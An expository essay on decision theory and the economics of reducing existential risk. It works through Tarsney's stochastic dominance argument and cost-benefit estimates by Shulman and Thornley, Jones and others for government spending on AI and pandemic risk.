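One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) gives the example of two tickets for one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails, and each pays nothing otherwise.

| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
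|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 0% | 50% |

Although the Tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket because, for any amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more.

This comparison doesn't depend on how much risk the buyer will accept. Someone who maximizes expected value, someone whose utility has a ceiling and someone who follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule would all choose the Tails ticket. But the principle doesn't settle many other choices. It permits choosing a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is more likely to save at least one life.

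### Adding the same uncertainty to both options

The forum post *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* compares making one person happier for certain with a 10% chance of making 20 people happier. The gamble has twice the expected value, but neither option dominates the other, because the safe option is more likely to help at least one person and only the gamble can help 20.

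Now suppose that the rest of the universe adds an unknown whole number to the result. This number is negative if misery outweighs happiness there. Zero is the most likely number, and each further step in either direction is 5% less likely than the one before. The table shows the chance that the total reaches various levels.

| Total of at least | Safe option | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 83.4% | 83.7% |
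| 0 | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| 40 | 6.9% | 7.8% |

The long shot is ahead at every total, including those not in the table, for the same reason as in the earlier example about ancient Egypt. The safe option makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls exactly one short of a target. The long shot covers any shortfall from 1 to 20, although it succeeds only a tenth of the time. When the target is low, each shortfall is 95% as likely as the next smaller one, so the 20 shortfalls together are 12.8 times as likely as a shortfall of one. The long shot succeeds in a tenth of those cases, so it makes the difference 1.28 times as often as the safe option. With higher targets its advantage is at least as large.

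If each step were 10% less likely than the last, the 20 shortfalls together would be only 8.8 times as likely as a shortfall of one. The safe option would then have the better chance of reaching very low totals, so neither option would dominate. The long shot therefore dominates only if the background is spread widely enough.

### Two theorems

Tarsney proves that, in general, an option with a higher expected value than another will stochastically dominate it once the background is spread widely enough, provided the background's tails are heavy enough. The tails are heavy enough if each further step from the middle lowers the probability by no more than some fixed percentage. A bell curve doesn't meet this condition, however wide it is, because each step lowers the probability by a larger percentage than the last. Far enough down its lower tail, a shortfall of one is much more likely than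 all larger shortfalls together, which favours the safe option.

The spread of the background distribution matters relative to the stakes. A later version of *Exceeding Expectations* measures this spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which falls by a fixed percentage with each equal step away from its peak, and its interquartile range is ten times the gap between the best and worst results of the two options. The option with the higher expected value is then certain to dominate if its expected advantages exceed its expected disadvantages by more than about 15%.

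Tarsney's other theorem is that if neither option dominates without the background, every background has a probability below which a long shot cannot dominate, however large its prize. In the example with 5% steps, shortfalls of every possible size are together only 20 times as likely as a shortfall of one, so even a prize large enough to cover all of them must have a probability above 5%. A 4% chance of helping a trillion people helps 40 billion people in expectation, but does not dominate helping one person for certain.

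Tarsney illustrates both results with an agent who is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value. She can do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving either 2 or 2,000 lives. The table shows how likely the rescue must be. It includes a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails than a Laplace distribution.

| Prize | Higher expected value | Dominates, Laplace background | Dominates, Cauchy background |
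|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | above 25% | above 25.2% | above 26.0% |
| 2,000 lives | above 0.025% | above 0.30% | above 0.95% |

With the small prize, stochastic dominance requires almost the same chance of success as expected value does. With the large prize, it requires a chance at least 12 times as high. The Cauchy distribution makes the gamble harder to justify because, with the same 95% range, it concentrates more of its probability near the middle, and once the tails are heavy enough, making them heavier doesn't compensate for that.

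### The threshold for a long shot

For a choice between a sure payoff and a small chance of a vast one, Tarsney derives an approximate rule. The long shot dominates if

probability of success > sure payoff / interquartile range of the background.

As the range of possible background values widens, the sure payoff becomes less likely to make the difference, whereas a vast prize is limited mainly by its own probability. The rule is accurate to within a factor of about two. In the example with 5% steps, the interquartile range is about 28, so the rule gives a threshold of 1/28, or 3.6%, while the true threshold is 5%.

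Once the prize is much larger than the background's range, increasing it further hardly changes the threshold, which is nearly the same for 10^52 lives as for infinitely many. Tarsney compares saving 100 lives for certain with cutting existential risk by 10^-9. The long shot is likely to dominate if the background's interquartile range is well above 10^11 lives. If the cut in risk were 10^-30, the range would have to exceed 10^32 lives, even though the expected gain with 10^52 lives at stake would still be 10^22 lives.

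The rule can overturn some conclusions of other decision theories. With a range of 10^14 lives, a career with a 10^-7 chance of securing a vast future dominates saving a million people for certain. A donor with the bounded utility function from the previous section valued such a career at only 1,000 lives when she considered it alone. If she applies that function to the total value of the world, she must instead prefer the career to saving the million people.

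### A gift of $3,500

Tarsney applies the rule to a donor who can save one life for about $3,500 or spend the money on reducing existential risk. His conservative estimate of 4 × 10^-17 per dollar and Todd's estimate of 10^-13 per dollar imply that her gift would lower the risk by

- conservative: 3,500 × 4 × 10^-17 = 1.4 × 10^-13
- Todd: 3,500 × 10^-13 = 3.5 × 10^-10.

Survival might not lead to a vast future, so Tarsney divides both figures by a hundred. He thinks it would be too pessimistic to give humanity less than a 1% chance of achieving most of its potential if it survives the century. The probabilities that the gift secures a vast future are then 1.4 × 10^-15 and 3.5 × 10^-12.

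Since the sure payoff is one life, the threshold is one divided by the interquartile range of the background, measured in typical human lives.

| Interquartile range | Threshold | Conservative estimate | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 10^-9 | too low | too low |
| 10^11 | 10^-11 | too low | too low |
| 10^14 | 10^-14 | too low | high enough |
| 10^17 | 10^-17 | high enough | high enough |

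Tarsney's 2019 paper suggests a range of at least 10^9, which would leave both estimates far below the threshold. He considers that figure conservative. More than 10^21 vertebrates have probably lived on Earth, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. If a typical vertebrate counts for one ten-thousandth as much as a person, together they matter as much as 10^17 people. Even modest uncertainty about how well their lives went would then give a range of 10^14, and life elsewhere could widen it much further.

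At 10^14, the threshold lies between the two estimates, as Tarsney also finds. He adds that even a 1% credence in an estimate as optimistic as Todd's would be enough. That credence contributes 0.01 × 3.5 × 10^-12 = 3.5 × 10^-14, more than three times the threshold. Tarsney therefore thinks the gift to existential risk probably dominates.

That conclusion depends heavily on animals or aliens. About 10^11 people have ever lived. If their lives were the only source of uncertainty, the range would probably be no more than about 10^11, and neither estimate would be high enough. The weakness of the estimates also weakens the argument. A gift that could backfire may fall below the threshold even on Todd's figure.

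### What the donor may still refuse

Tarsney does not think that stochastic dominance requires people to organise their lives around remote chances of catastrophe. For instance, you might be carrying a new pathogen without symptoms, and humanity's survival might depend on whether you infect anyone. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require you to avoid restaurants and concerts and wear full protective equipment to work every day.

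Suppose these precautions would require a sacrifice worth a hundredth of a life and would lower the risk of extinction by 10^-18. With 10^17 future lives at stake, they would save a tenth of a life in expectation, ten times the sacrifice. But with a background range of 10^14, the threshold is 0.01 / 10^14 = 10^-16, a hundred times the reduction in risk. You may therefore refuse, and you could still refuse if 10^52 lives were at stake. You may also take the precautions, because a long shot below the threshold is rationally optional.

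This freedom shrinks as background uncertainty grows. If the range were 10^17, the threshold would be 10^-19 and you would have to take the precautions. The same is true of Bostrom's mugging. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, about 1/36,500 of a hundred-year life, and gives the mugger a 10^-16 chance of keeping his promise. If Pascal cares only about the total happiness in the world, a background range of 10^9 lives gives a threshold of about 3 × 10^-14, so he may keep his wallet. With a range of 10^14 lives, the threshold falls to about 3 × 10^-19, and he must hand over the wallet if the promise is large enough. Tarsney accepts that some choices that look like muggings may turn out to be obligatory. He thinks the case for stochastic dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities.

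### Futures worse than extinction

The calculation for the $3,500 gift assumes that a future that is not vastly good adds nothing, but some futures could be vastly bad. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future has a 99% chance of being worth 10^17 good lives and a 1% chance of being as bad as 10^17 miserable lives. Preventing extinction still has an enormous expected value, but it also slightly raises the chance that the total value is below, say, minus 5 × 10^16 lives.

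A background with an interquartile range of 10^14 rarely produces totals that low by itself. Saving one life therefore gives a donor a better chance of avoiding such totals than helping humanity to survive, and neither option dominates. Dominance would return only if the background's spread were comparable in scale to the future. This is a serious gap in the argument for anyone who, like Kosonen, gives a terrible future more than a negligible probability.

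### The shape of the background

The argument also depends on the probabilities we give to extreme totals of value in the universe. *Exceeding Expectations* offers three reasons to expect heavy tails. One is that thin tails would imply absurd confidence about neighbouring totals. We would have to think a total of minus 18,946,867,974,834 units vastly more likely than a total one unit lower, although no evidence distinguishes the two.

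Another reason is that nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe. Astronomers can measure its curvature only roughly, and if it is finite, a smaller curvature means a larger universe. One reasonable prior for the curvature makes the probability density of a volume V proportional to V^(−5/3), which has a very heavy tail. With that prior, and uncertainty about whether life is good or bad on average, the total value of the universe has heavy tails in both directions.

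The third reason is that someone who is nearly sure of a thin-tailed distribution but gives some credence to a heavy-tailed one ends up with a heavy tail, because the heavy-tailed possibility dominates at extreme values. If she assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a Laplace distribution a hundred times as wide as her bell curve, the threshold rises to only about six times the figure from the rule.

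As in the Egyptian example, the long shot would not dominate if the total had a lower limit. An infinite universe causes a different problem, because its total value may be undefined. Tarsney assumes that some theory can compare infinite worlds, but philosophers have not agreed on one. He points out that infinite worlds are at least as much of a problem for expected value as for his own approach.

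The background must also be independent of the donor's choice and of whether her project succeeds. A commenter on the *Layman's Summary* gives an example in which Anna gains 1 unit of welfare if a coin lands heads under one plan, or half a unit if it lands tails under another, and nothing otherwise. The first plan is better for her and dominates. But if Ben gains 1 unit on heads under either plan, the first plan no longer dominates, because total welfare can be zero under the first plan but is always at least half a unit under the second.

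| Coin | Total under the first plan | Total under the second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 1 |
| Tails | 0 | 0.5 |

The second plan is now certain to produce at least half a unit, while the first has only a 50% chance of doing so. Neither plan dominates the other, even though neither affects Ben. The first loses its dominance because his welfare depends on the same coin as Anna's. Work on AI risk could have this structure. If the difficulty of controlling advanced AI determines both whether a grant succeeds here and whether civilisations elsewhere survive, the value of the rest of the universe is not independent of the grant's success.

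### Whether distant lives should matter

Many people will object that a donor's choice between two charities should not depend on fish that died millions of years ago. Tarsney answers with the case of Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist. He can choose either 100 years of happy life for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. Then he learns that a box will add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with an interquartile range of 20,000 years.

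Methuselah's reason for choosing the safe option was that it guaranteed him 100 happy years. The box removes that guarantee, and the long shot now gives him a better chance of reaching 100 happy years, or any other total. Tarsney thinks Methuselah clearly ought to choose it. Someone who cares about total welfare, no matter whose it is, is in the same position because they are uncertain how much welfare the rest of the universe contains.

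The comparison is less convincing for donors who are not impartial in this way. Methuselah will live through the years from the box, so he has a reason to care about the total. A donor may instead care about what her own gift achieves. The *Layman's Summary* notes that Tarsney's argument concerns the total good in the universe and may not apply to someone who wants to maximize the difference she makes. For her, one option still saves a life for certain and the other almost certainly does nothing, however many fish have lived.

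Tarsney's argument allows a donor to depart from complete impartiality by also giving weight to keeping promises or helping her friends, provided that these considerations simply add to the total value of the world. Background uncertainty will still restrict her choices unless she gives these considerations a weight comparable to billions of lives. A donor who cares only about average welfare, or who thinks that extra lives matter less in a populous universe, does not add up value in the way the argument requires.

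Wilkinson counts sensitivity to distant events as a drawback of rejecting fanaticism, and Tarsney's result shows how widespread that sensitivity is. A commenter on the *Layman's Summary* objects that this sensitivity also undermines an attraction of utilitarianism, that we can ignore people our actions do not affect. Another replies that cluelessness already makes a donor's choice depend on whether a butterfly flaps its wings. But the butterfly matters because it might change what the donation achieves, whereas the lives of extinct fish matter here even if they provide no evidence about the donation's effects.

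## The case for reducing AI risk that counts only people alive now

A government that gave no weight to future generations might still have good reason to spend heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe would kill its own citizens. The United States has about 330 million people, and its agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. Suppose a programme lowered the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points. It would save 330,000 American lives in expectation, and the benefit would be

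330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion.

This calculation requires no assumptions about people who might never exist, and its smallest probability is one in a thousand. But it depends on the monetary value placed on a life and on the estimate that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, and they derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, researchers either ask people directly or infer the figure from their behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous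 jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Multiplying this figure by a whole population is controversial. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death cannot pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be valued at $3.3 quadrillion, more than a hundred years of national output. The problem is smaller for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which would be valued at $10,000 per person, about an eighth of annual output per person. Even so, people who had given up that much would be less willing to pay for further safety.

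Road-safety rules that save 330,000 lives in expectation will save roughly that many, whereas the AI programme has a 99.9% chance of saving nobody. Both reduce each citizen's risk by the same amount, so someone who judges a policy by each person's chances will value them equally, though someone who dislikes relying on a small chance of a large benefit may not.

Actual spending suggests a much lower value per life. According to Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, the economist Judith Chevalier inferred from spending on asteroid defence that society values a life at about $750,000. At that value, the $3.3 trillion would fall to about $250 billion. But governments may spend little on asteroid defence simply because they neglect rare disasters.

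### An ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, which they define as events killing at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) into a 17% risk over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

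They propose a package that includes research on AI safety, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and measures against nuclear war. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. The benefits are then

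- expected American lives saved: 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500
- value at $7 million each: $1.27 trillion
- value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years: $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes the test even without counting benefits to the next generation. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the effect. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

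However, the costs they itemise add up to about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Almost all the rest would go to preventing pandemics, and the case for that spending has support that the case for AI safety lacks. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. The whole package could therefore be worth its cost even if the AI spending were useless.

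Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds. The exercise makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doubts that this was the best amount, but it suggests that people will pay a great deal to avoid dying.

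In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety until a one-off extinction risk arrives. They should spend more on safety as long as another dollar adds more to the expected value of their remaining lives than it would add to their enjoyment now. The risk that remains is

(1 − φ)δ + φδ × (1 − ξ)^n,

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, ξ is the fraction of that removable part that a full year's GDP would remove, and n is the number of years' GDP that people spend. In the main case δ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the risk arrives after ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. These inputs are assumptions, and Jones varies them widely.

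| Change to the main case | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, but only as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

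Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is far above what anyone spends now.

The recommended shares are too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million per life is worth only $33,000 per person. The problem appears to come from mismatched units, because the model values a remaining life at 180 years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

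If the model counts the cost of all ten years of spending, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The best amount would also be zero in most of the simulations. Spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP.

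In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) says Jones's central conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, seems "incontrovertible". That conclusion may still be true, since the first few billion dollars could go to much more cost-effective projects than Jones's formula assumes. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. At $10 million per life, that sum would have to lower the risk by only 0.003 percentage points to be worth spending.

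### The smallest reduction that passes

The same calculation gives a general test. A project breaks even when its cost equals the number of people at risk, multiplied by the value of a life and by the reduction in risk. For $1 billion and 330 million Americans, the smallest reduction that passes is

10^9 / (3.3 × 10^8 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^-7,

or about one in 3.3 million. Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions raise this to one in 650,000, and a value of $750,000 per life raises it to one in 250,000.

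The table applies the test to the estimates of risk reduction from earlier sections and to the first dollars spent in Jones's main case. The last column counts all 8 billion people alive. For comparison, vitamin A programmes save a life for about $3,500.

| Estimate | Reduction in risk per $1 billion | Benefit to Americans per dollar | Cost per life saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, all extinction risks | 10^-4 | $330 | $1,250 |
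| Greaves and MacAskill, AI safety | 10^-5 | $33 | $12,500 |
| Jones, first dollars in the main case | 1.2 × 10^-7 | $0.41 | $1 million |
| Tarsney, biosecurity | 4 × 10^-8 | $0.13 | $3.1 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, divided by 50,000 for the optimiser's curse | 2 × 10^-10 | $0.0007 | $625 million |

Tarsney's figure covers only extinction, so it leaves out the ordinary pandemics that biosecurity also prevents. AI safety work may likewise prevent smaller accidents.

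The estimate of how much AI safety spending reduces risk matters much more when future lives are left out. If 10^17 future lives were at stake, each valued at $10 million, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate would put the benefits at ten billion times the cost. Counting only living Americans, the benefits are 33 times the cost. If the estimate were 50 times too high, the benefits would fall below the cost, and nobody has evidence good enough to rule out an error of that size. If the spending raises the risk, it fails the cost-benefit test whatever value is placed on a life.

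### The same project for a government and a donor

AI safety may be a good use of a government's money but a poor choice for a donor, because the two have different alternatives. The American government compares it with other ways of protecting Americans, for which it will pay millions of dollars per life saved. A donor can compare it with vitamin A supplements. Even if she counts everyone alive, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves more lives than the same amount spent on supplements only if it lowers the risk by more than about one in 28,000. That threshold is over a hundred times higher than the government's.

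Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is below that threshold, and 80,000 Hours' estimate is above it. A donor who leaves out future people therefore has to decide which guess is closer to the truth. The vitamin A programme also helps children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

Individuals have almost no self-interested reason to pay for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that an American who gives one dollar lowers her own risk of death by 10^-14, which is worth a ten-millionth of a dollar to her. A government can solve this problem by taxing everyone, since each person then benefits from everyone's contributions.

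### Spending beyond the threshold

A government that counts only its citizens should stop spending more to reduce the risk when another $1 billion would lower it by less than 1 in 3.3 million. If it also counted 10^17 future lives and gave each the same dollar value, it should continue until another $1 billion lowered the risk by only 1 in 10^15. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept this second policy. It might mean building underground colonies, paying researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, and cutting pensions and medical care to cover the cost.

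They also argue that the extra spending would reduce existential risk very little, because the best measures would already have passed the ordinary test and measures against the same danger partly duplicate one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease begins to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the second removes only another 0.25.

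This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but a small remaining risk is unimportant only if the future is not very large. With 10^17 lives at stake, a further reduction of one thousandth of a percentage point would save a trillion lives in expectation. Someone who accepts the argument from large numbers would still regard the ordinary policy as a terrible compromise. The strongest defence of the policy is that governments might adopt it and that citizens have a right to reject the alternative.

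The two arguments also favour different projects. A refuge for a few thousand people would hardly improve the average citizen's chance of survival, but it might allow humanity to recover. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. A government concerned with present lives should therefore give nuclear war more weight than one concerned mainly with the distant future. It would give almost no weight to dangers that might arise a century from now, because at a discount rate of 7%, a life saved in 100 years is worth less than 1/800 of a life saved today.

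Shulman and Thornley would take future people into account to the extent that people alive now care about them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. People may be open to paying for this. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

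### What delay would cost

Safety measures can also delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and faster economic growth. In an earlier paper, which his slides summarise, Jones calculates the chance of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise growth to 10% a year. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, they should accept a one-off risk of 33%. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain more from staying alive than from buying more things. But if AI would also halve death rates, even people with these preferences should accept a risk of about 25%, because for someone who cares only about her own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe.

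This objection hardly affects the argument from large numbers, since a few years' delay is trivial compared with a billion-year future, but it is much more serious for the argument from present lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, 30 million more people would die if it were postponed for a year. The delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least about 0.4 percentage points (30 million / 8 billion). The threshold would be lower if we counted years of life instead of lives, because most people who die are old.

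These losses come from delay, and not all safety work causes delay. Governments can fund tests and research while development continues. Jones's earlier question was also whether to develop AI or give it up forever, while a short pause would sacrifice only a small part of the benefits. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends the earlier paper to pauses, originally contained a coding error. The corrected results, from August 2025, favour a pause under some assumptions. The right length for a pause depends on how quickly AI would cure diseases, which is about as uncertain as how dangerous AI would be.

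### Policy based on uncertain probabilities

Transport agencies can estimate the effect of a safety rule from accident records. For AI they would have to rely on expert opinion, which critics may consider too weak a basis for spending billions in public money. Price replies that cost-benefit analysis often has to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. No large trial could have settled the disagreement, but the managers still had to decide whether to launch.

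Price's example works well for the baseline risk but less well for the risk difference. The engineers who opposed the launch knew that waiting for warmer weather would protect the seals they were worried about. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much a billion dollars of AI research would reduce the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley answer that their estimates do not need to be accurate as long as the true values are above a fairly low threshold. That is a good reply for measures that are very unlikely to do harm.

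### Whether a higher risk makes people less patient

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging the risk of extinction can make people less willing to invest in preventing it. People value a future benefit less if they may not be alive to enjoy it. Suppose an individual has a chance m of dying each year from ordinary causes, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit t years away by

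(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t.

If births replace deaths, someone who cares as much about her descendants as about herself can ignore m, because her descendants will still receive the benefit. But M still matters to her, because extinction would kill them too. If M rises from 0.1% to 2% a year, a benefit 30 years away falls from 97% of its full value to 55%. She then has less reason to invest in anything that brings benefits slowly, including slow research on preventing extinction.

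Growiec and Prettner treat M as fixed when they derive this result. Spending that lowers M also makes people more likely to enjoy every later benefit, and Growiec and Prettner accept that a society could approve a measure it believed would work. In Jones's model, a higher initial risk raises the recommended spending, even after the units are corrected. This is because safety spending in his model removes a share of the risk, which achieves more when the risk is high, and because the benefit arrives within ten years.

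The paradox is more troubling if the danger is permanent. As in Thorstad's model of recurring risk, a higher risk then means a shorter expected future, so preventing extinction this year is worth less. Growiec and Prettner derive their effect from a model and do not test whether people who learn about extinction risk become less patient.
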